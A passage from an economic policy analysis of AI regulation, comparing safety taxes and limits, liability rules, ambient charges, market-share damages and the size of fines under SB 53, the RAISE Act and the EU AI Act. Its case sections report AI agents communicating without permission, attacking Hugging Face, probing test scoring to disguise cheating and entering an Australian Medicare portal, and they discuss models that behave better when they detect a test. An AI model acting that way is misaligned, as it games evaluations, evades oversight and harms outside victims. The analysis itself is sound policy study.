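Prices do better when several developers have different costs, because those that can provide safety cheaply provide more of it. With five developers whose cost shocks are independent, the result for *B* = −6 changes from −2 to +0.4, which favors the price. If their costs rise and fall together, the result stays at −2. In this example, the price loses its advantage once the correlation between costs exceeds one-sixth. The correlation for frontier developers is probably higher than that, because they use similar methods and buy similar chips.

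The calculation also assumes that safety at one company can make up for its absence at another. That is reasonable for pollution, where a river benefits equally whichever factory cuts its discharge. But an attacker can choose the least protected model. A price that lets the developer with the highest costs do the least may leave that developer's model open to attack, so each developer needs to meet a minimum standard for this kind of harm.

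Limits also have a practical advantage, because a price requires officials to measure how much safety a developer provides, while a limit only requires them to check whether that safety reaches a certain level. In Weitzman's example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby water, inspectors can hardly record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but they can easily see whether a mine has installed the required equipment. An inspector checking whether an AI developer has installed a required filter is in a similar position.

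#### Harm over time and across borders

*Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* finds that prices tend to work better than limits when harm accumulates, as it does with greenhouse gases. Copies of open-weight models also accumulate, but the paper finds that the case for limits is stronger when the stock decays slowly. A downloaded model doesn't decay, though it may become obsolete.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that states or countries that regulate separately should each apply the comparison of slopes to their own costs and benefits, provided their uncertainties are independent. This condition is doubtful for AI, because California, New York and the EU regulate the same few models, and the same discoveries would surprise all three.

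### When harm and cost rise together

The formula contains no term for uncertainty about harm. If each unit of safety turns out to prevent $3 more harm than officials believed, a limit and a price will both have produced too little safety, on average by the same amount. The developer doesn't respond to the surprise under either one, because it pays for safety and not for the harm. The uncertainty about harm that remains after the biology trial is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer a limit to a price.

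Uncertainty about harm can affect the choice of instrument if harm and cost are correlated. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, criticized environmental economists for generally treating uncertainty about benefits (the harm avoided) as irrelevant for two decades. In a footnote, Weitzman had already corrected for the correlation by subtracting *k*/*C* from the advantage of a price, where *k* is the covariance of the two shocks, a measure of how far they move together.

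Suppose that, in the case that favored a price (with *B* at −1), whenever safety costs $2 more than expected, it also prevents $2 more harm. The developer still gives up the tenth unit of safety and saves $11, but that unit would now have prevented $12.50 of harm. Society loses $1.50, where it previously gained 50 cents, because the price leads the developer to cut back on safety when safety is worth more than expected.

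This could easily happen with AI. A model that turns out to be better at hacking than expected may need more elaborate filters, and each successful attack with it may do more damage. A new jailbreak could likewise make safeguards both more expensive and more urgent, and both cases favor limits.

The correlation can also be negative. If computing becomes cheaper, developers can monitor their customers at lower cost, and attackers can afford to run more attacks. Safety then costs less and is worth more, and a price encourages developers to provide more of it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for frontier AI, so officials who assume that the correlation is zero are guessing.

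### Developers who disagree with officials

So far the developer has known its own costs and officials have had to estimate the harm. But under liability, the developer also has to predict how much harm it will pay for. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what happens if developers are more optimistic than everyone else and officials can't observe their beliefs.

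The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can sell to everyone or only to a test group. The more people use the product, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer can expand sales or withdraw the product.

In the subscription example, suppose there are a million potential customers and each yearly subscription benefits the buyer and seller by a combined $900. The harm to outsiders is either $200 or $3,800 per subscription. Officials think the two are equally likely, so they expect an average harm of $2,000, but the developer is 90% sure the harm is $200. Selling to everyone for a year would certainly reveal which figure is correct. Selling to a quarter of them would have a 50% chance of revealing it, and selling to 1% would have a 10% chance.

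| Policy | Customers in the first year | Chance of learning the harm | Net benefit over two years, as officials expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for actual harm | 1,000,000 | 100% | −$750 million |
| Tax equal to the harm officials expect | 82,000 | 29% | $10 million |
| Limited test, then approval or withdrawal | 25,000 | 16% | $28 million |

Under liability, the developer expects to pay $560 in damages per sale and keep $340, so it sells to everyone at once. It would eventually pay for all the harm, but that doesn't deter a developer that doesn't believe the harm will happen.

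The tax works better because officials base it on their own estimate. At $2,000 a sale, the developer loses $1,100 on each test customer. It still tests on more than three times as many people as it should, because it is far more confident than officials that the result will let it sell profitably in the second year. A higher tax would shrink the test, but the right rate depends on how optimistic the developer is. If officials asked, the developer would have a reason to understate its optimism so that it pays less.

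With a limit, officials don't have to know how optimistic the developer is. They set it at 25,000 test customers, the number they calculate is best, and any developer more optimistic than they are will use the whole allowance. In the second year they approve general sale if the harm proves to be $200, and otherwise keep the product off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-step rule like this gives the best possible result in their model, while a flat tax per sale generally doesn't, whatever its rate.

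Taxes do not always fail. Once the test results are in, a tax works as well as an order, because officials can set it at zero for a safe product and at the full sale price for a dangerous one. A tax that confiscates a developer's revenue unless the developer chooses exactly the right test group would also match the two-step rule, but it would be a tax only in name. If developers and officials agree about the risk, damages for actual harm give the best result, provided the developer can pay them.

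The model also uses society's beliefs, here the officials' beliefs, to evaluate every policy, so it assumes the developer is wrong. If the developer's 90% estimate were correct, selling to everyone at once would gain $970 million over the two years, and the limited test only about $109 million. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether officials judge the risk better than an optimistic seller. A seller whose profits depend on optimism is more likely to be wrong than officials are, but officials may be too cautious because they hear more about mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals.

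### Tests that mislead

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the harm in the test period equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. A single test may therefore understate or overstate the long-run harm, but tests do neither on average. This assumption would be false for a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

Astra never attacked the infrastructure that OpenAI left open as bait. This may be because it is safer than its predecessor, or because it is better at recognizing bait.

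Even a fairly low rate of false passes can make a test useless. Suppose the test in the example always passes a product that does $200 of harm per sale, but sometimes also passes one that does $3,800. Approving the first kind gains $700 per sale, and approving the second loses $2,900. If a dangerous product passes more than 24% of the time, officials should refuse approval even after a pass, so they might as well not test. They would also have trouble measuring that rate, because a product that deceived the test once would deceive it again.

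Human attackers can mislead a test too, because someone who finds a way around the safeguards during a limited release may keep it secret until the model is available to everyone. The choice of testers also matters. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real case of the testing they have in mind. But Anthropic chose organizations that defend important software, so their good behavior is weak evidence of how anonymous customers would behave.

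Customer tests are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If one sale in ten million leads to a catastrophe, a test with 25,000 customers has a 0.25% chance of revealing it. It can measure common harms, such as fraud, far better than the harms that worry people most. For rare disasters, officials would have to rely on experts who try to make the AI fail, which the paper's model leaves out for simplicity.

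The risk that a test is misleading is not a reason to prefer a corrective tax, because officials would use the same test results to set the tax. Damages depend less on the test, since courts look at harm that has already happened. But by then the product has been on general sale, and the harm may exceed what the developer can pay.

The two-step rule also requires that withdrawal works, which it doesn't once an AI model's weights have been published or stolen. When a release can't be reversed, the model behind the rule implies a simpler test, which is that officials should allow the release only if they expect the benefits to exceed the harm, because they can't undo it whatever they learn later.

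Finally, the model includes only one developer. When there are several, a competitor may offer a substitute for a dangerous product that officials withdraw, and each company has a reason to let its competitors bear the cost of discovering a harm that their products share.

### Waiting for better evidence

Officials could also slow adoption until they know more. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology will cause a disaster, and this learning doesn't depend on how widely people use the technology. Waiting therefore provides information but sacrifices some output, and the best course is to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster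 would do more damage.

Joshua Gans, another economist, reached a different conclusion in the same year by assuming instead that people discover the harms of AI only by using it. In that case, they learn nothing by delaying. Guerreiro and colleagues summarize his finding as an argument for faster adoption when society can reverse it.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose again that each sale causes either $200 or $3,800 of harm and produces a gain of $900, but everyone now agrees that the lower harm has a five-in-six chance. The expected harm is $800, so the average net gain is $100 a sale. The table shows the expected net gain per customer over two years, assuming that a year is long enough to learn the true harm, either from the passage of time or from use.

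| Decision | Time reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now, with the option to withdraw | $683 | $683 |
| Sell now, with no way to withdraw | $200 | $200 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $583 | $100 |

If officials can withdraw the product, selling now is better whether time or only use would reveal the harm. Waiting would forgo $100 from the first year's sales in the first case and far more in the second. If officials can't withdraw the product, waiting is much better if time will reveal the harm, but worse if only use will. The case for delay is therefore strongest when nobody can undo the release, as with open-weight models, and researchers can study the danger without putting the product on sale.

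These figures are for an early sale that does only ordinary damage. If the first year could bring a disaster that kills thousands of people, officials should treat even a subscription service as partly irreversible, because switching the model off, which takes a company minutes, would not undo the deaths. They would then have a reason to wait. But delay also deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws, and those flaws may cause irreversible losses too.

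Researchers can study some biological risks without a sale, as they did in the Boston trial, but they would have to work much faster to inform release decisions. Nearly eight months passed between the trial's first session and its publication, and the paper already pointed to newer biology-specific models that make fewer errors. An authority would have to either wait for such a trial before each release, holding back most models until they were close to obsolete, or rely on evidence about their predecessors.

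## Harm that cannot be traced to one seller

The calculations so far assume that somebody can tell which developer's product caused a loss, but sometimes nobody can. The harm may consist of many losses so small that no victim will investigate or sue. A single large loss may have several possible sources, as when a hospital knows that its attacker used an AI model but not which developer's. Or the attacker may have used an open-weight model, whose developer can't see who runs it or stop them.

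### Many small losses

In the earlier example of diffuse harm, AI made fraudulent messages slightly more convincing and ten million people each lost an extra $50. A victim who spent a day tracing the message she received would lose more in wages than she could recover. American courts allow class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. But these victims received different messages from different criminals using different models, and a judge might find that their claims have too little in common. A state attorney general could sue for all of them, but would still need to know which developer to sue.

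Diffuse harm is easier to estimate than a catastrophe, because millions of small losses follow a fairly steady pattern. No victim can prove that AI made the message she received more convincing, but officials could use bank records and surveys to estimate how much losses rose as models improved. They still could not divide the total among developers. Environmental economists have studied a very similar problem: rain washing fertilizer from many farms into one lake.

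### A charge on the total

An inspector can measure the pollution in a lake but can't tell which farm it came from. Karp, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, notes that an ordinary corrective tax can't work here because it requires measuring each polluter's emissions. Taxing something easier to estimate, such as soil loss, doesn't solve the problem because the farms that lose the most soil aren't always the ones that pollute the water. Similarly, the customers who buy the most tokens from an AI developer aren't always the ones who do harm.

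Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every farm around a lake for the lake's total pollution above a target. She published the idea in a journal in 1988, and economists now call it an ambient tax.

Suppose three AI sellers together cause $90 million of fraud a year, and officials set a target of $60 million. Each seller pays the full $30 million excess. If one seller installs better filters that prevent $10 million of fraud, the total falls to $80 million and its charge falls to $20 million. That seller saves $10 million, the same amount its filters save the victims, although nobody has measured its share of the fraud.

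If the three sellers split the $30 million equally, the same filters would save the seller that installed them only $3.3 million. That seller would not buy filters costing $5 million and would hope its competitors bought some. Segerson's charge removes this reason to free-ride, but the government has to collect $90 million for an excess of $30 million.

Her general formula for each seller's payment when the total is above the target is:

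*T* = *t*(*x* − *X*) + *k*

Here *x* is the total harm, *X* is the target, *t* is the charge per unit of excess, and *k* is a fixed penalty for exceeding the target. In the example, *t* is 1 and *k* is zero. If the total is below the target, the fixed penalty does not apply and the first term is negative, so the government pays the sellers.

Officials can also use the penalty alone. If filters cost $8 million and reduce the chance of missing the target from 50% to 40%, the filters are worth buying only if the penalty is at least $80 million per seller. To set the penalty, officials must know how much each seller's precautions change the chance of missing the target. Segerson thought that for farms this would take a model of each watershed, and nobody has a similar model for AI fraud.

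Luck affects the bill under either version. A wet spring can wash more fertilizer into the lake, and a new criminal gang can increase fraud whatever the AI sellers do. But under the charge per unit, a seller that prevents $10 million of fraud still pays $10 million less than it otherwise would have. The scheme may suit AI better than farming in one respect, because a large developer, unlike one farm among thousands, can expect its own precautions to noticeably reduce the total.

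### Paying for other sellers' harm

The charge gives sellers the right incentive to take precautions, but it can be very unfair. If the three sellers cause $60 million, $20 million and $10 million of the fraud, the third pays $30 million, three times the harm it causes. It may leave the market even though its product is worth more than its full cost to society. The government could preserve the incentive and still give each seller a refund that didn't depend on the seller's conduct or the total harm. But a careless new seller would still raise every seller's bill.

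The sellers can also gain by acting together. Filters that cost $25 million and prevent $10 million of fraud are a net loss for society, and no seller would buy them alone. But they would reduce the three sellers' combined charges by $30 million, so the sellers would profit by sharing the cost. The sellers would also save $30 million by hiding $10 million of fraud from officials, which may be a more serious problem than overspending on safety.

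Sellers could also gain from payments for keeping harm below the target. If total harm fell to $45 million, $15 million below the target, the government would owe each of the three sellers $15 million, or $45 million altogether. Segerson acknowledged that such payments could far exceed the benefit, because each polluter gets credit for the whole reduction. She suggested combining a lower charge with a fixed penalty. A later paper, *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, uses the threat of the charge to persuade polluters to meet the target without being charged.

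All these versions require officials to measure the total harm. For fraud, they would have to separate the losses that AI caused from those that would have happened anyway, and a mistake would make every seller's bill too high or too low.

The method fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose each of three developers has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Their combined expected harm is $3 billion a year, but the observed harm is zero in 99.7% of years, however careful they are. If officials set the target at $3 billion, each developer would receive $3 billion in a normal year. After a disaster, each would owe $997 billion, which perhaps none of them could pay.

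### Dividing a loss by market share

Courts face a different problem when they know the size of a loss but not who caused it. Suppose three developers have 45%, 35% and 20% of the market, and an attacker uses one of their models against a hospital without leaving any sign of which. If the models are equally dangerous, even the largest developer is less than 50% likely to be the source, so the hospital can't meet the ordinary standard of proof against any of them. The next hundred victims can't either, even though the three developers together caused all the losses.

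The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumor and a precancerous condition because her mother took the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years neither Sindell nor the companies could tell which of them had made the DES her mother took.

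The court first considered its 1948 decision in *Summers v. Tice*. Two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court had held both liable for the full damage unless one could clear himself. But both hunters were defendants in that case, while Sindell's suit involved only a few of the 200 companies, and the one responsible might not be among them.

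The court rejected her argument that the companies had acted together, because companies that copy each other's methods have not necessarily agreed to do wrong. It also declined to hold each company liable for following a common industry standard. A federal court had suggested that approach for six makers of blasting caps, but 200 drug companies were too many, and the government had shaped much of their testing and labeling.

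The court created a new rule by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the product, each company pays a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the dose that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't start making DES until after Sindell was born.

The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay for an injury that, much more likely than not, it had nothing to do with, and that the majority never defined a substantial share. The first objection is correct about any single case but much weaker across many cases. If 100 hospitals each lose $1 million, the developer with 45% of the market pays $45 million, which is about the damage its products would be expected to cause if all three developers' models are equally dangerous.

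That assumption was reasonable for DES because every company used the same formula. AI developers use different safeguards, and the table shows what happens if the smallest developer's model causes six times as much harm per sale as the other two developers' models.

| Market share | Payment under ordinary proof | Payment by market share | Harm caused if the models are equally dangerous | Harm caused if the smallest developer's model is six times as dangerous |
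|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $0 | $45 million | $45 million | $22.5 million |
| 35% | $0 | $35 million | $35 million | $17.5 million |
| 20% | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |

In the last column, the smallest developer causes $60 million of harm and pays $20 million. If it spent $10 million on filters that halved its harm, total harm would fall to $70 million and its payment to $14 million. That would save it only $6 million, so it wouldn't buy the filters. Market-share liability therefore makes developers pay as a group but gives each only a weak reason to be safer than the others. Segerson's charge would have saved this developer $30 million, the full reduction in harm.

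A court could adjust the shares for risk, but it would then need the same kind of safety rating as a tax scaled to harm. A court that knew about the sixfold difference would also know that the smallest developer was 60% likely to be the source of any given loss. If it accepted that statistic as ordinary proof, which courts are often reluctant to do, the developer would pay for every loss, including the $40 million that it didn't cause.

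New York's highest court raised a similar difficulty in 2001, when it refused to divide liability among handgun makers by market share. Part of its reasoning was that guns are not identical and the makers had marketed them differently. A developer would probably make the same argument about AI models and would have a good chance of winning.

The best argument for the rule is that it would give developers a reason to keep records. Under ordinary rules of proof, a developer is safer from lawsuits if it keeps no logs. If *Sindell* applied, a developer with complete logs might show that none of its customers had carried out the attack, while one without logs would have to pay its share. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software standards require companies to keep records that auditors can follow from design to use. They argue that such documentation protects responsible companies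 from liability.

Even so, clearing a developer would be harder than showing that a drug company started production too late to have caused the harm. An attacker can split his work among several accounts and models, so finding nothing in one developer's records is weak evidence that its model wasn't used. Keeping every customer's requests for years would also threaten privacy and create a valuable target for thieves.

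### The source of the Hugging Face breach

In the July 2026 break-in, a single company, OpenAI, had trained the models, run them and kept the records. Even so, its public admission came eight days after the main attack ended.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs within hours, but it couldn't identify the model or tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

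OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates when OpenAI discovered its own role. The table adds the later disclosures. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also lists most of these disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they disclosed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Announced the break-in, with the source unknown |
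| July 17 | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Received an internal security alert and began to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Told Hugging Face and the public |
| July 28 and 29 | OpenAI | Said the unreleased model was a research prototype, and named its outside reviewers |
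| July 29 | Hugging Face | Published its technical review |
| August 5 | OpenAI | Described the agents' unauthorized communication at a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published their full reports |

OpenAI could connect the attack on Hugging Face to the agents because it had records of their actions and written reasoning on its own systems. The alert that started its investigation concerned suspicious activity inside the company, not the attack. If the agents had caused no trouble at OpenAI that week, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

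Outside reviewers then checked parts of the account. OpenAI said it had worked with CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examined the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

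Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts. The team found that some 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were copies of the unreleased prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later sold to the public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. No outsider could have divided responsibility between the two models without those transcripts.

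OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. But METR and Redwood found in their review that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

But the reviewers did not search independently for the culprit. They relied on records from OpenAI, covered only July 7 to 13, and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. They took no payment, and METR says OpenAI's redactions left out nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The strongest reason to believe the attribution is probably that OpenAI had so much to lose by admitting it.

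Hugging Face didn't sue, even though the source of the attack was known. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources, and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that was not a victim of the attack, filed the first suit on September 29. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that the nonprofit alleged OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. California sued in November.

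### Open-weight models

If the attacker had used an open-weight model on his own computers, no developer would have had any transcripts to find. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains that the organization running such a model becomes responsible for its security and legal compliance. That is reasonable for a bank but of little use when a criminal gang runs the model.

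Each of these instruments is much less effective for open-weight models. A tax on sales collects nothing from a free download. A rule can require the developer to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can retrain it to comply and run it without any separate filter. A victim will seldom be able to show which model an attacker ran, and a developer sued under *Sindell* could never clear itself because it has no logs of how the model was used. Segerson's charge would count the harm from open-weight models in the total, but their developers could do little to reduce that harm after release, and sellers of closed models would pay for it too.

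Market share is also hard to define when some products are free. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the top ten models by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight in August 2026. Yet closed developers took 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. The periods differ and OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but a court that divided damages by revenue would probably charge open-weight developers very little, while one that used tokens might charge them most of the total. Neither measure includes models that people run on their own machines.

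Before a model is released, officials could require its developer to leave some dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for users to reverse than training the model to refuse. They could also regulate the hosting companies that run open-weight models for customers. The strongest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Mozilla, which advocates open models, lists a setup with at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can keep logs and check its customers. But smaller open-weight models run on a single chip, and they will improve.

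Hadfield's proposed national register would put some of the burden on buyers. Businesses would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone who isn't authorized to work. This requirement could reach foreign developers, who would need to register to sell to those businesses. Officials could suspend a model's registration if they found a serious danger. Hadfield leaves open whether the requirement should cover models that a business uses only internally. It wouldn't stop criminals from using unregistered models, because they wouldn't check the register.

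Closed developers still have a lead, though estimates of its length vary with the test:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
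| Sebastian Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days for the best open-weight model and 177 days for the best American one |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the first estimate and Tom's Hardware the second. The others come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch's figure is the most relevant to cyberattacks. If that lag holds, then in March or April 2027 an open-weight model will match the cyber capabilities Astra had at its September launch. OpenAI expects open models to soon have capabilities comparable to those of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

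A rule that binds only closed sellers delays misuse more than it prevents it, because attackers can switch to open-weight models once those catch up. Suppose a new capability would cause $100 million of harm a month for two years, and the rule prevents 90% of that harm until attackers can switch. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, the rule prevents $540 million of the $2.4 billion total, or 22.5%. If they take three months, it prevents about 11%.

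The delay could be more valuable than these figures suggest if defenders use it well. Developers can give vetted defenders early access to a closed model so that they can repair flaws during those six months, before an open-weight model can exploit them. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly hospitals and other slow-moving organizations install the repairs.

Restricting open-weight models would also take a tool away from defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

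## Enforcement: detection, prosecution and penalties

Most AI laws can't reach criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Frontier developers are easier to reach because they have offices, bank accounts and paying customers, but they still need a reason to obey. California, New York and Illinois set fines that are tiny for companies of their size, and rely largely on the companies to disclose their own violations.

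### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a gamble in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He later recalled that the idea came to him when he was late for a student's exam and had to decide whether to park illegally. In its simplest form, his theory predicts that a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the state catches and punishes it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

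Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises the $100 safeguard from the subscription example, but the developer sells 100,000 subscriptions without it and saves $10 million. If California treats this as one violation of the framework, it can fine the developer at most $1 million, so the developer gains at least $9 million even if it is certain to pay. To deter the developer, the fine would have to exceed $20 million if the chance of punishment were 50%, or $100 million if the chance were 10%.

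A $1 million fine can still deter small violations. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected fine exceeds the savings on a violation involving fewer than 5,000 subscriptions. With a 10% chance, that threshold falls to 1,000.

Becker noticed that a state can often get the same deterrence more cheaply by raising the fine than by hiring inspectors. To make the company account for the full harm, the state should set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of punishment. The missing safeguard causes $180 million of expected harm over 100,000 sales, so if the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine should be $1.8 billion. This only works if the company can pay and the law allows a fine that large.

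The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection. If officials discover half of all violations, file suit in 40% of those cases, and win half of the suits, they punish only 10% of violations. Nobody knows the real figures for AI developers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies are detected.

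### Maximum fines and Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50.2 billion.

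The table compares that figure with the maximum fines in California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act (reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 and Article 101 of the EU AI Act. The last two columns show each maximum multiplied by the chance of punishment.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Anthropic's 2026 revenue | Expected fine at 10% | Expected fine at 50% |
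|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.006% | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% (about $1.5 billion) | $151 million | $753 million |

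Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but a $1 million fine would make no noticeable difference to its revenue or its loss.

Europe's maximum fine is large enough that even a 10% chance of incurring it would outweigh the savings from leaving the $100 safeguard out of 1.5 million subscriptions. But the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the revenue of a company growing this fast. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would be capped at 3% of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million, which is less than 0.3% of its estimated 2026 revenue. The Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate, so it may be far below the maximum.

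Both California and New York considered larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The superseded RAISE Act text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even these fines would have deterred the developer that saves $10 million only from a repeat violation, and only if the chance of punishment was above one in three.

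None of the three state laws defines what counts as one violation, which can greatly affect the maximum fine. If a developer leaves a promised filter switched off for 30 days, a New York court could count one failure to follow the framework and limit the fine to $1 million. If the court counted each day as a separate violation and applied the higher limit for later violations after the first day, the maximum would be $88 million. Uncertainty about how a court will count violations may deter companies more than the stated amounts do.

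### Penalties other than fines

A court order that stops sales can cost a developer much more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $184 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales for a day would delay or destroy revenue equal to 61 times New York's largest single fine. An order against one model would affect less revenue, but it would remove the gain from breaking the rule.

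SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, but California's attorney general could probably get an injunction under the state's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop business practices that violate other laws. New York's attorney general can seek similar orders against repeated illegal conduct in business. An earlier version of New York's AI law expressly allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but the final penalty section mentions only civil penalties.

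The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or denying officials access to evaluate a model. Without the second kind of fine, a company might withhold evidence of a larger violation.

The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete the product of their misconduct. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models developed with customers' photos without proper consent. A frontier developer that had to delete a model would lose the money it spent on training and the sales the model would have made. Courts would probably hesitate to order this for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

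A developer that sells shares faces another kind of penalty, because American securities law lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains false claims that matter to investors. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some of its shareholders planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If the price fell 10% after the truth about a safety failure came out, buyers at the $74 midpoint could claim about $6.1 billion. But the law will do little for safety if investors don't care about a failure that harms only outsiders.

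Shareholders also have limited power to replace managers who cause such losses. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders will hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will generally elect a majority of the board. The trust's members are supposed to weigh the public interest, so they could punish a careless executive when shareholders could not.

### Incident reports and the Medicare portal

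A developer usually learns of its own violations before anyone else does. SB 53 requires it to report a critical safety incident, but a company that weighs only the financial consequences may stay silent. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected penalty for failing to report is at most $100,000, while a report could lead to an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a state can get violators to report themselves by fining them no more than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the fine for a hidden violation is $1 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine for a self-reported one should be at most $100,000. SB 53 has no such discount. It keeps incident reports out of public records, which makes reporting less damaging to the developer but also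 prevents customers and victims from reading the reports.

An intrusion in Australia is a good test of these duties. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the access. Like the Hugging Face break-in, it would probably qualify only if it injured someone, caused more than $1 billion in damage, or involved a model deceiving OpenAI. A model can enter a system it was supposed to leave alone without deceiving its developer.

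If the access did qualify, California's law would have required OpenAI to report it within 15 days of discovery. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told Australia on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later, so a report to California on the same day might or might not have met the deadline. Under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, a report that day would have been at least a week late, but neither state's law was in force yet.

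Even a prompt report might not have helped Australia. A developer sends its report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may forward it to the federal government but has no duty to warn a foreign victim. Australia's data breach law requires the organization that holds people's data to notify them, but it can't do so until it knows of the breach. A simple remedy would be to require developers to tell any outsider whose systems their models have entered, whether or not the intrusion could have been catastrophic.

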